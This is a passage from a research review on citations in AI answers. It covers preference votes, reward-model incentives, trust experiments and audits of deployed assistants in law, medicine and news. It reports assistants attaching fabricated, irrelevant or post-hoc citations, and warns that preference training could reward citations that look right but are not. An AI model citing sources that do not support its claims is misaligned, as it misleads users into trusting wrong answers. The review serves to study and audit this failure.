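*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers, who had access to the cited sources, chose between two answers to a scientific question.

Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites one paper four times scores 0, and an answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. With the other measured features held constant, a lead of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points. The same lead in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points.

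The apparent conflict with the Search Arena result, where answers with more citations tended to get more votes, may come from a difference in what was measured. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, which is closer to measuring diversity. Hou and colleagues accounted for diversity separately, so a higher citation count in their analysis often means that the answer cites the same papers again. The voters also differed, and researchers may find repeated citations more tiresome than casual users do.

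A smaller set of 169 comparisons, judged by 31 annotators at PhD level, gave larger effects in the same directions, 11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for number. These annotators also penalised mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list, by 10.1 points for each standard deviation. A mismatch occurs when a number such as [7] has no entry in the list, or an entry has no number in the text. Readers can spot this without opening the sources, so the penalty shows that the annotators looked at the citations, but it doesn't show that they checked them against the sources. Neither analysis measured whether the cited papers supported the answers. The smaller set compared only two models, which limits how far its results apply.

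### Checking in real conversations

Few people normally compare two answers side by side. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied what users wrote after a single answer. They used conversations that users had shared publicly and ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to release for research. A language model identified replies that checked the answer ("Where does it say 14?") or challenged it ("My list says 12"). Of 368,644 replies to an answer with a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7 percent checked or challenged it, and the rest continued without visible doubt.

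The share of users who verify answers could be higher than this, because someone who carries on may have looked at the document in another window. It could also be lower, because someone who asks "Are you sure?" has only consulted the same model again. The data also leave out every answer that got no reply, including those that users went away to check. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the checking and challenging labels in a sample, but nobody measured how many such replies the language model had failed to label.

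Visible doubt varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five of these exchanges, users checked or challenged answers in over 70 percent of their replies. These sceptical conversations made up 14.0 percent of those that began with a request for technical help and 12.4 percent of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2 percent of those about writing. The difference may reflect how easily people notice a failure, since someone whose computer still doesn't work knows that the advice was wrong.

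Biswas and Lin found language that appealed to research, reports, experts or another outside authority in 31.9 percent of answers, but a written web address in only 1.33 percent. The real gap is probably smaller, because the detection program seems to have wrongly flagged about a third of the appeals to authority, and the saved conversations may lack some links that users saw on screen. Even so, a user who reads "according to the official notice" and sees no link has to find the notice before checking it.

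People expressed more doubt about answers that included a web address. Relative to carrying on, they were 1.73 times as likely to check these answers as answers without one, and 1.86 times as likely to challenge them. Links may help people find errors, or people who already doubt the assistant may be more likely to ask for links. Observational data can't distinguish between these explanations.

The conversations don't record whether users clicked on sources. Click logs do, but users who don't click may still care about errors. They may already know the answer, recognise the name of the site beside the link, or look the fact up somewhere else. When the model is rarely wrong, checking may also not be worth the effort, so they can sensibly skip it. Clicks are ambiguous too, because people also follow links just to read more. A stronger test would vary how serious a mistake would be for the user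 and see whether people open more sources when it would be more serious.

### When votes become a reward

Votes also influence how future models behave. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that these comparisons don't record why someone preferred an answer.

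If a reward model learned the Search Arena pattern exactly, a supporting citation would add 0.29 to an answer's score and an irrelevant one would add 0.27. Pages on the right topic are easier to find than pages that support a particular claim, so training would encourage the language model to add more citations but do little to make them correct.

This is a projection, since Miroyan and colleagues did not train a model on their votes. But a reward model can learn to favour irrelevant citations even if they only tend to appear in answers that people like for other reasons. Miroyan and colleagues suggest combining predicted preferences with separate measures of factuality and of whether citations support their claims.

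There is some direct evidence that preference training can change how models cite. In *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, Ando and Harada (2026) gave 402 people pairs of Wikipedia sentences and asked which sentence should have a citation. People chose medical sentences over those from every other category, between 57 and 76 percent of the time. This fits the survey finding that people care more about explanations when the stakes are high.

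They then trained five models on about half of the choices with direct preference optimisation. On the remaining choices, agreement with people rose by 11.8 percent for the smallest model and 9.7 percent for one large model, but fell by 1.6 percent for another large model. The training taught the models where people want citations, but it didn't involve the cited sources, so it couldn't teach the models to choose sources that support their claims.

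Developers often replace human voters with language models, which are cheaper. Hou and colleagues tested four such judges, none of which could open the cited sources. The judges' preference for an answer fell by 5.9 to 20.1 points when the researchers put false years in its reference list or scrambled the words of the titles. It fell by only 2 to 4 points when they swapped the references' web addresses so that the links no longer matched the titles, which a user would notice at once on clicking one. This smaller drop was significant for only two of the judges.

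Hou and colleagues recommend giving voters clear rules for judging citations and tools that show the relevant passages. They also recommend giving AI judges access to the sources. These changes could make votes a better measure of citation correctness, but not of citation faithfulness, because a voter can't judge faithfulness by reading the cited passage.

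## Experiments on citations, trust and reliance

Votes for answers with citations can't show that people preferred them because of the citations. Experiments can test this by giving two groups the same answer and showing the sources to only one. Biswas and Lin point to two results from such experiments that seem hard to reconcile. Access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but citations can also raise trust when they only weakly support the answer.

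### Citations that few people checked

In March 2024, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 online workers each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own choosing through a purpose-built website and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10 (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*). Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a small number after the answer that showed a web address when the participant held the mouse over it. For about half of the people who saw citations, the addresses came from a Google search on the answer. For the rest, they came at random from searches on other participants' questions.

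ChatGPT wrote the answer before the search ran, so even the valid citations were post-rationalisations, and no participant saw a faithful one.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant. After adjustment for age, politics and other characteristics, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and random citations by 0.13.

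Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence is weak. They report no direct test of the 0.13-point gain. Answers whose random citations participants had checked scored 7.55, slightly below answers with no citations, though that difference wasn't significant.

The statistics also need some caution. The three groups add up to 305 people rather than 303, which probably matters little. A bigger problem is that the analysis of variance seems to treat some 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten and a generous rater is generous every time. When people give m ratings each, and two ratings from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the standard error should grow by a factor of about

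√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ were 0.3, the standard errors in this experiment would nearly double. The gain from valid citations would still be barely significant, at 2.3 standard errors, but the gap between valid and random citations would be only 1.6 standard errors and no longer significant.

That gap is also puzzling because participants had to use the mouse to find out that a citation was random, and they checked only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent. For those answers to lower the average by 0.27 points, trust in them would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But the checked answers with random citations scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. People who had found a random citation also did not trust later answers significantly less. Part of the gap may come from differences between the people in the two groups.

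People gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the idea, based on the work of the philosopher Annette Baier, that trusting someone means not monitoring them. But this is a correlation, and people may check because they doubt an answer or doubt it because of what they find. Some checks may also have been accidental, since a mouse is more likely to pass over a citation number when there are five than when there is one. Among people who saw five citations, 58 percent checked at least once, compared with 25 percent of those who saw one.

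The experiment can't show whether citations helped participants judge which answers to trust, because participants chose their own questions and nobody graded the answers. It supports only the claim that showing a basis for an answer raises trust.

### The same answers with working and broken links

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 Americans. Everyone read the same nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines for adults. One group saw only the text. Other groups saw it with reference links or other additions, or in the format of an ordinary search result. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness on seven-point scales, and Li and Aral averaged these ratings into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share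 the answer with a friend.

| Difference from the AI answer alone | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference links | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| Ordinary search format | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| Highlighting of uncertain statements | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 (not significant) | +0.011 (not significant) |

The effect of the links on trust was small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation. It was also less certain than the main analysis's p-value of below 0.001 suggests, because that analysis too treats each person's nine ratings as separate. In a stricter test, Li and Aral randomly shuffled people among the groups 500 times. The shuffled groups differed by at least as much as the real ones 3 percent of the time for trust and 4.4 percent of the time for sharing. The effect of links remains statistically significant in this test, but the effect of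 the ordinary search format on trust does not.

For seven of the nine questions, the researchers then made a second version of the answer with one bad link, and they showed three of these versions to each participant in the link group. The bad link was broken in five versions and led to an irrelevant page in two. A bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points, which was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.05 to +0.01, so a bad link probably lowered trust by no more than about half the amount that the links had added.

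For irrelevant pages alone, the interval is about −0.14 to +0.12, so an irrelevant link could have eliminated the whole gain without the experiment detecting it. The evidence that validity makes no difference is therefore fairly strong for broken links but weak for irrelevant ones, which are more like the citations a model produces when it post-rationalises badly.

Participants could have noticed a bad link, since the links were clickable and they knew from the start that some information might be fictitious. But they had to click that particular link, because the others in the answer still worked. People with links spent only about six seconds longer on each page than people without them, which is hardly enough time to read several articles. They also clicked slightly more, but the count includes the clicks needed to enter ratings.

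People in the link group spent the most time on the first answer they saw, so Li and Aral checked whether a bad link there lowered trust and found no sign that it did. Most participants probably never discovered the bad links, so the experiment can't show that people don't care about them.

The experiment also happened to include wrong answers with links. Google's answer about fighting inflation recommended tax cuts and higher government spending, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Links significantly raised trust in this answer. They did not significantly raise trust in an answer about vaccines that misreported the ages for which its source recommended a booster. The inflation result comes from only one of the nine questions.

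Li and Aral in effect ran Jacovi and Miller's test for warranted trust when they secretly damaged the links, and trust hardly changed. The links also had a larger effect on people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology. Both groups may have fewer other ways to judge an answer.

### When people have to give an answer themselves

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how people used a language model's answers. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and help from a fictional assistant called Theta. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants didn't know that Theta was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. Its answers came alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources,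 or with both. The explanations gave supporting details, whether or not these reflected how the model reached its answer.

The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

| Shown with Theta's answer | Agreement when Theta was right | Agreement when Theta was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
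| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Without any support, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference between these two effects was significant, but Kim and colleagues don't report the 6.2-point rise as significant on its own. The evidence that sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore stronger than the evidence that they made people more likely to accept right ones. Still, the result for sources is the best support in these experiments for the claim that showing what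 an answer is based on helps people judge when to trust it.

Explanations sometimes helped people catch errors. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put roughly half the continent's people in Brazil. People accepted 69.7 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones.

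Participants opened at least one source for 25.8 percent of the answers that came with sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, and 45 opened at least one every time. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 percent of the time, compared with 24.2 percent for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5 percent for people who had no sources. Since people chose whether to click, some of this difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to open sources.

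Even after opening a real and relevant source, people gave the wrong answer 63 percent of the time. The earlier calculation of what a check is worth assumed that people catch 80 percent of errors. If they catch only 37 percent, the average saving falls from $40 to $18.50 for a model that is right 95 percent of the time. These questions were unusually misleading, and errors about a contract may be easier to spot, but 80 percent seems optimistic for a quick look at a source.

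Theta was also wrong far more often than a good assistant would be on simple factual questions. If a is the share of answers that the assistant gets right, and people react to each kind of answer as they did in the experiment, the share of questions that people get right is

with sources alone: 73.4% × a + 31.8% × (1 − a)

with an explanation and sources: 79.9% × a + 23.1% × (1 − a)

Sources alone are better only when the assistant is right less than about 57 percent of the time. If it were right 95 percent of the time, people would get 71.3 percent right with sources alone, 75.2 percent with an explanation alone and 77.1 percent with both. Someone who copied every answer would get 95 percent right. People might trust a better assistant more. But the calculation supports those who put accuracy first, because once a model is usually right, rejecting its right answers can cause more errors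 than accepting its wrong ones.

### How sources can impress people and still expose errors

The experiments' results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Ding et al. and Li and Aral asked people how much they trusted an answer, while Kim et al. recorded whether people adopted it.

Kim and colleagues also collected ratings, which look much like the results of the other two experiments. On a seven-point scale, sources raised people's ratings of how well Theta justified its answer from 2.58 to 4.45 when it was right, and from 2.81 to 3.90 when it was wrong. People's confidence in their own final answers rose in both cases too. Yet sources also made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, an effect the researchers could see in what people did but not in their ratings.

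The sources also differed in quality. Theta's sources were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, so reading one could show a user that Theta was wrong. A user who checks a random citation can learn only that the citation is bad, and learns even less from a broken link. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources or broken links would presumably not help people and might make a bad answer look more trustworthy.

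The tasks also gave people different reasons to be careful. With Theta, participants had to decide which of two answers was right. In the other two experiments they only rated answers, and some participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment may have asked questions they could already answer. The stakes in all three experiments were far lower than in signing a contract, and participants received only a few dollars. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts aloud to researchers, and they opened sources 63.8 percent of the time. People may check much more when they have a reason to be thorough.

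Trust can also fall without any clear change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that annotates answers to scholarly questions with their claims and evidence. In a test, 26 people trusted the language model less with this interface than with an ordinary one, by 0.44 standard deviations. But their reliance on the model and their confidence did not change significantly. With so few participants, the test could easily have missed a modest change in reliance.

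### Colour-coded answers

With only a link, readers have to work out which parts of an answer the source supports. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) tried marking those parts in the answer itself, in two experiments with 208 people in total. In the first, 104 IBM employees read an answer about Beyoncé's films next to a source text that the researchers told them to treat as accurate. About half of the answer was wrong. The researchers coloured parts of it from red to green according to how well the source supported them. They call this rating a factuality score, but in this report's terms it measures groundedness.

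Participants most liked the version that coloured every phrase, and found its answer easier to check than plain text. They also trusted the system more, even though the answer was the same and still half wrong. This may be reasonable if the tool reliably marks its own errors. But Do and colleagues set the scores by hand, and an automatic checker would sometimes colour a false phrase green. Every participant also saw the plain version first, so the order may explain some of the difference.

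In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting lowered trust. Trust fell 0.34 points further when they marked only doubtful statements, in orange, than when they also marked well-supported ones in green. Readers may take a few orange marks as a warning about the whole answer, while green marks may reassure them about the rest. Neither experiment recorded whether the colours led people to accept more right answers or fewer wrong ones.

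### Evidence one click away

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers checked claims from professional fact-checking websites. They saw an AI system's verdict on each claim, a score for how certain the system was, and two evidence documents that they could open on the same page. Some workers also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain. They then decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

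Participants overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the system was right or wrong and whether it was certain or not. Participants given explanations used the evidence less often, but relied on it when an explanation seemed flawed. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the evidence. This fits the finding by Ding and colleagues that checking is associated with lower trust, though both results are only correlations.

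Warren and colleagues' experiment shows that people value evidence when it is easy to open. They draw a stronger conclusion, that accessible evidence has powerful effects on decisions, but the experiment can't show this because every participant had access to the evidence.

The researchers originally asked people whether each claim was true. In early trials, participants often read the evidence and ignored the system, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. With a short document and enough time, a user may not need the model's answer. Sources matter more when the documents are too long to read in full, but errors are then also harder to find.

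### What users think a citation means

Some users take a citation as a statement about where the answer came from. In the think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses at least partly explained how it had reached its answers, two of them because of the sources. One said that a citation implies "I'm giving you this information because it came from this source". Three participants who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed that ChatGPT could explain how it had reached its answers.

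When a model attaches a source after writing its answer, a user who believes the answer came from that source is mistaken about how the model produced it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis that includes the fact-checking experiment, warns that unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence and hide how a model fails.

None of these experiments tested whether such a belief harms users when the answer is right and the cited passage supports it. Any harm might appear only after the document changes.

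### Advice from organisations

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research that could show whether people notice errors in advice from an organisation's assistant, such as one run by an airline, a hospital or their employer. The review separates reliance from scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it). All 18 studies in its table deal with reliance, six with verification and two with scepticism. When people in these studies stop following wrong advice, it is often unclear whether they checked it or only became suspicious.

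Blanchard and colleagues find showing sources more promising than general warnings. In one study they cite, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better. Very little of this research tested an organisation's own assistant, so the effect of a familiar logo is largely unknown.

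In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot misled a customer although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal held the airline responsible. A link to the right page would have made the chatbot's answer easy to check, but the Theta results suggest that many customers would not have opened it.

### When a false source does harm

Li and Aral found that even broken links raised users' trust, so higher trust does not show that users need a basis for an answer.

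The results from Kim and colleagues come closest to showing that users need grounding. People rejected Theta's right answers 32.8 percent of the time when it gave no support and 21.8 percent of the time when it added an explanation, so a bare answer can leave people worse off even when it is right. But explanations also led people to accept more wrong answers, so they may have helped by persuading people rather than by grounding the answers. Showing participants Theta's track record might have worked as well. They did not know how often Theta was right, and someone who knew that it was right 99 percent of the time would have had little reason to reject its answers.

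A false source can do more harm than no source, because a missing source can alert readers that an answer may be unsupported. After the experiment, 29 of the participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no sources, and one called missing links "a red flag". An irrelevant or invented source removes this warning, and most readers won't open the link to check. Voters in Search Arena also favoured answers with irrelevant citations, and audits have found many unsupported citations in real products.

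In a hypothetical example, a model gives 90 right answers with good sources and 10 wrong answers with none. Readers accept 80 percent of answers that have a source and 60 percent of those that don't, so they accept 72 right answers and 6 wrong ones. If the model starts attaching false sources to its wrong answers, and nobody opens them, readers will accept 8 wrong answers and still 72 right ones. A survey would show that trust in the model had risen, even though the only change was that readers believed two more wrong answers.

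## Audits of deployed assistants in search, law, medicine and news

In the experiments on trust, researchers chose the sources that people saw and sometimes deliberately made them faulty. How often users see a bad citation in practice depends on the product. Auditors measure this by entering questions into these products and comparing the answers with the cited pages.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions to ten models with web search from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. The questions were titles of posts from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and covered subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and programming. Over 15 days in March and April 2026, the models produced 112,000 answers with about 1.27 million citations. For 761,495 of those citations, the researchers could download the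 cited page and score the result.

### Real links that mislead

GPT-4o mini scored each citation from 1 to 5 on fidelity, suitability and alignment, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure. Fidelity, a graded version of citation correctness, is how well the page supports the sentence that cites it. Suitability is whether that type of source is credible on the subject. For example, a personal blog may be good enough for a cooking question but not for a medical one. Alignment is whether the page's purpose fits the user's, so a sales page cited in answer to a factual question fails.

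Of the citations, 30.6 percent failed on fidelity, 27.1 percent on suitability and 5.1 percent on alignment. In most of the fidelity failures, the claim was absent from the cited page. The judge labeled these citations "fabricated", and they made up 24.5 percent of the total. It found full support for 61.2 percent.

A model can attach a fabricated citation to a true statement. xAI's Grok wrote that YOLO v1, a program that finds objects in images, has 24 convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, and it cited a tutorial that mentions neither number. Both numbers are correct and come from a 2016 research paper, but a reader could not confirm them by checking the tutorial.

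Seo and colleagues also compare all ten models on one medical question, how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains. Every model concluded that ordinary fish-oil supplements contain almost none, so a test of accuracy would have scored them the same. But all six citations from Anthropic's models supported the sentences they were attached to, while 80 to 100 percent of those from each Google and Perplexity model did not.

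Some of the failures are debatable. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4 percent of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The judge scored this as fabricated, and a keyword search confirmed that the page does not contain the figure. But the page estimates 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, and

1 − 921,000 ÷ 146,600,000 ≈ 0.994

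The source therefore supports the number, which a reader could confirm with a calculator. Seo and colleagues present the example as typical of OpenAI's models, so the failure rate for those models may include some numbers that were legitimately calculated from the source.

### Reasoning models and providers

Two of the providers offered a standard model and a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers.

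| Model | Scored citations per answer | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Sonar (standard) | 11.4 | 34.1% | 30.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 6.8 | 18.0% | 31.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (standard) | 8.8 | 40.5% | 24.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 9.0 | 42.6% | 24.6% |

Perplexity's reasoning model had about half as many fidelity failures as its standard model, while xAI's reasoning model did slightly worse than its standard one. Neither reasoning model chose noticeably more suitable sources. Seo and colleagues conclude that reasoning, when it helps, affects how a model uses its sources and not which sources it gets. That is plausible, but only the Perplexity pair supports it. Perplexity's reasoning model also gave far fewer citations, so it may have left out the doubtful ones, and it is a "Pro" model that may differ from the standard one in other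 ways.

The differences between providers were larger. Anthropic's models failed on fidelity in 12.9 percent of citations and on suitability in 31.3 percent. OpenAI's models failed on fidelity in 43.8 percent and on suitability in 11.7 percent. GPT-5 took 41.8 percent of its citations from official institutions, compared with about 12 percent for Anthropic's models. Anthropic's models cited blogs and social media about a third of the time.

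Part of the gap in fidelity may come from how the researchers chose the text to check. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they compared the page with two sentences of the answer around each citation marker. For Anthropic and Google, they used a block of text that the company's interface returned with the link. The two sentences are more likely to include something that the page does not support. In the only Anthropic citation that the paper prints, the text attributed to the answer matches the source word for word. If Anthropic's interface was returning text from the page, the judge was comparing the page with itself, and the low failure rate would be weak evidence that the answers were faithful.

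Seo and colleagues also report that the provider explains 88 to 96 percent of the variance in citation quality among the ten models. But their published sums of squares imply that it explains only about 7 percent of the variation in fidelity from one citation to the next, so knowing which company built an assistant doesn't help a user much in judging whether a particular link is good.

Depending on the model, between 71.3 and 96.1 percent of answers with scored citations had at least one that failed in some way. The paper's abstract turns the upper figure into "up to 96% of users", although the researchers counted answers and not people. This measure is also hard on models that cite a lot. If a share f of citations fail, independently of one another, then the share of answers with at least one failure among n citations is

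1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on fidelity in 13.1 percent of citations and averaged 12.7 scored citations per answer. If failures were independent and every answer had about that many citations, 83 percent of answers would contain at least one failure. The actual figure was 62.9 percent, probably because failures cluster in certain answers and some answers have few citations. This per-answer figure counts an answer in which one of thirteen citations fails the same as an answer whose only citation fails.

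Depending on the model, between 2.1 and 15.5 percent of citations pointed to pages that the researchers could not reach. GPT-5, for example, cited the US government's Fifth National Climate Assessment, an excellent source, at an address that had stopped working in June 2025.

### True law, wrong authority

LexisNexis, which sells research tools to lawyers, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested claims like this by putting 202 legal questions to three commercial tools and GPT-4 between March and May 2024. The commercial tools retrieved legal documents before answering, while GPT-4 answered without retrieving any.

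People scored each answer to lawyers' questions by hand in two steps. They first decided whether the answer was correct. If it was, they checked whether its main claims cited legal authority that supported them. An answer counted as accurate only if it passed both steps. A correct answer without citations counted as incomplete, as did a refusal. An answer counted as "hallucinated" if it was incorrect, or if it was correct but "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that did not support its claims.

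| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

The tools with documents hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which did so 43 percent of the time, though Westlaw's advantage was modest. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI mainly because it so often gave no complete answer. Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21 percent of its complete answers, Westlaw in 44 percent and Ask Practical Law AI in nearly half.

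The main results combine incorrect and misgrounded answers, so they do not show how often the tools stated the law correctly but cited the wrong authority. The peer-reviewed version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), gives a hypothetical example of this error. The answer correctly states that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, but it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, instead of *Obergefell v. Hodges*.

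For a lawyer, this answer is a failure even though it states the law correctly. A judge accepts a proposition of law on the authority of a statute or a court with the power to settle the question, and *Miranda* has nothing to do with marriage. The lawyer can't use the answer until somebody finds *Obergefell*, which the tool was supposed to do. If the lawyer files it unchecked, the other side can point out that the cited case is irrelevant, and the judge may then doubt the rest of the brief.

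This test is also stricter than most tests of groundedness because it considers whether the source still has legal authority. An accurate summary of an overruled decision is faithful to the document, but Magesh and colleagues count it as a failure because the decision is no longer law.

Many of the errors Magesh and colleagues found involved real cases. Westlaw's tool cited a Supreme Court decision, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the Court had held. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as if it were in force, and cited the decision that had struck it down. The researchers think such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases, since a lawyer who only confirms that the case exists will miss them. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of Westlaw's hallucinations, often even when the retrieved documents seemed relevant.

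Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without giving a citation. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and suppressed any case that Westlaw's database flags as bad law. If so, statements based on bad law were harder to check than others because their citations had been removed.

### What bad citations have cost lawyers and clients

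In October 2025, a court-appointed lawyer filed the opening brief in John Farris's appeal against his prison sentence. He had drafted it with CoCounsel, another Westlaw product. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that the judges grew suspicious partly because the file was called "CoCounsel Skill Results". According to Law360's *6th Circ. Axes Atty For 'Inexcusable' AI 'Transgressions'*, the opening brief contained three quotations that were not in the sources it cited, and the briefs misrepresented two of the court's earlier rulings.

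In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit removed Farris's lawyer and refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal. It also appointed a new lawyer and restarted the briefing, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572*. The court expressly left the merits of the appeal undecided, so Farris had to wait longer for a decision even if his argument was good.

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal prosecutor filed a brief with invented quotations and misstated holdings after failing to check a generative AI tool's output. The court publicly reprimanded him, and would have gone further if he had not already suffered professionally and left his post. In both cases, the lawyer was responsible for checking the brief. But as Magesh and colleagues point out, checking every proposition and citation by hand uses up much of the time that the tool saves.

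These cases show what can happen, but not how often. The audit's figures are also old, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in an online journal for legal researchers, advises caution because the study appears to have tested earlier versions of the products. It also lists the Farris case, which suggests that the problem has not disappeared.

### Medical statements and their sources

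SourceCheckup, an automated method that Wu, Wu and colleagues published in 2025, checks whether the sources cited in a medical answer support its statements. In Seo and colleagues' summary of the main result, up to 90 percent of responses were not fully supported by their sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, adds that responses with working links were not always fully supported, even when the model retrieved documents before answering.

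The 90 percent figure is an upper limit and applies to whole responses, which fail if a single statement lacks support. Suppose an answer makes ten statements, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being supported. Only 35 percent of such answers would be fully supported (0.9¹⁰). The rate for individual statements is more useful to a patient who acts on one sentence, such as a dose, while the rate for whole responses matters more to a doctor who copies the entire answer into a patient's notes.

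Checking that a source supports a medical statement doesn't show whether the source is good, and a statement that fails the check may still be true. In *Verified Misguidance*, the judge rated 38.3 percent of citations on medical, legal and financial subjects as unsuitable, compared with 21.1 percent on other subjects. One of Anthropic's models answered a question about exercise after giving blood by accurately citing a fitness app's blog. Perplexity's Sonar answered a question about probiotics and dirty water by citing a probiotics seller's blog for health claims that the blog did not make.

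The suitability scores are crude because they depend on the type of source and the subject, not on what the page says. A medical blog gets the lowest score whether a doctor or a supplement company wrote it, and the fitness app's warning about dizziness may well be sound. Neither audit followed patients, so neither can show whether poor citations led anyone to a worse decision.

### Sourcing problems in the news

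The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, scored AI assistants' answers separately for accuracy and sourcing. According to their guide to the results, participants from 22 broadcasters judged more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news in June and July 2025.

EBU (2025) reports serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, in 31 percent of answers and major accuracy problems in 20 percent. At least one significant problem of any kind appeared in 45 percent of answers.

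These three figures imply that between 11 and 25 percent of answers had a serious sourcing problem but no major inaccuracy. The share is at least 11 percent because at most 20 percent of answers had both problems. It is at most 25 percent because no more than 45 percent had either problem, which means at least 6 percent had both.

Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. According to the full BBC/EBU report, 72 percent of its answers had significant sourcing problems, compared with less than 25 percent for each of the other assistants. If each assistant gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 17 percent, which is below the overall rate of accuracy problems.

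Sourcing errors in assistants' answers about the news can also hurt the publisher. The report mentions answers that attributed an incorrect claim to a news organisation that had not made it. If that organisation is the BBC, readers who trust it may believe the claim, while others may recognise the error and blame the BBC.

The broadcasters have a stake in the result, since assistants compete with them for readers and the EBU has used the findings to press regulators to act. But their data also show improvement. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that 51 percent of answers had significant problems in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, and that the comparable figure in the second was 37 percent. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* reports that the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

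### Comparing the audits

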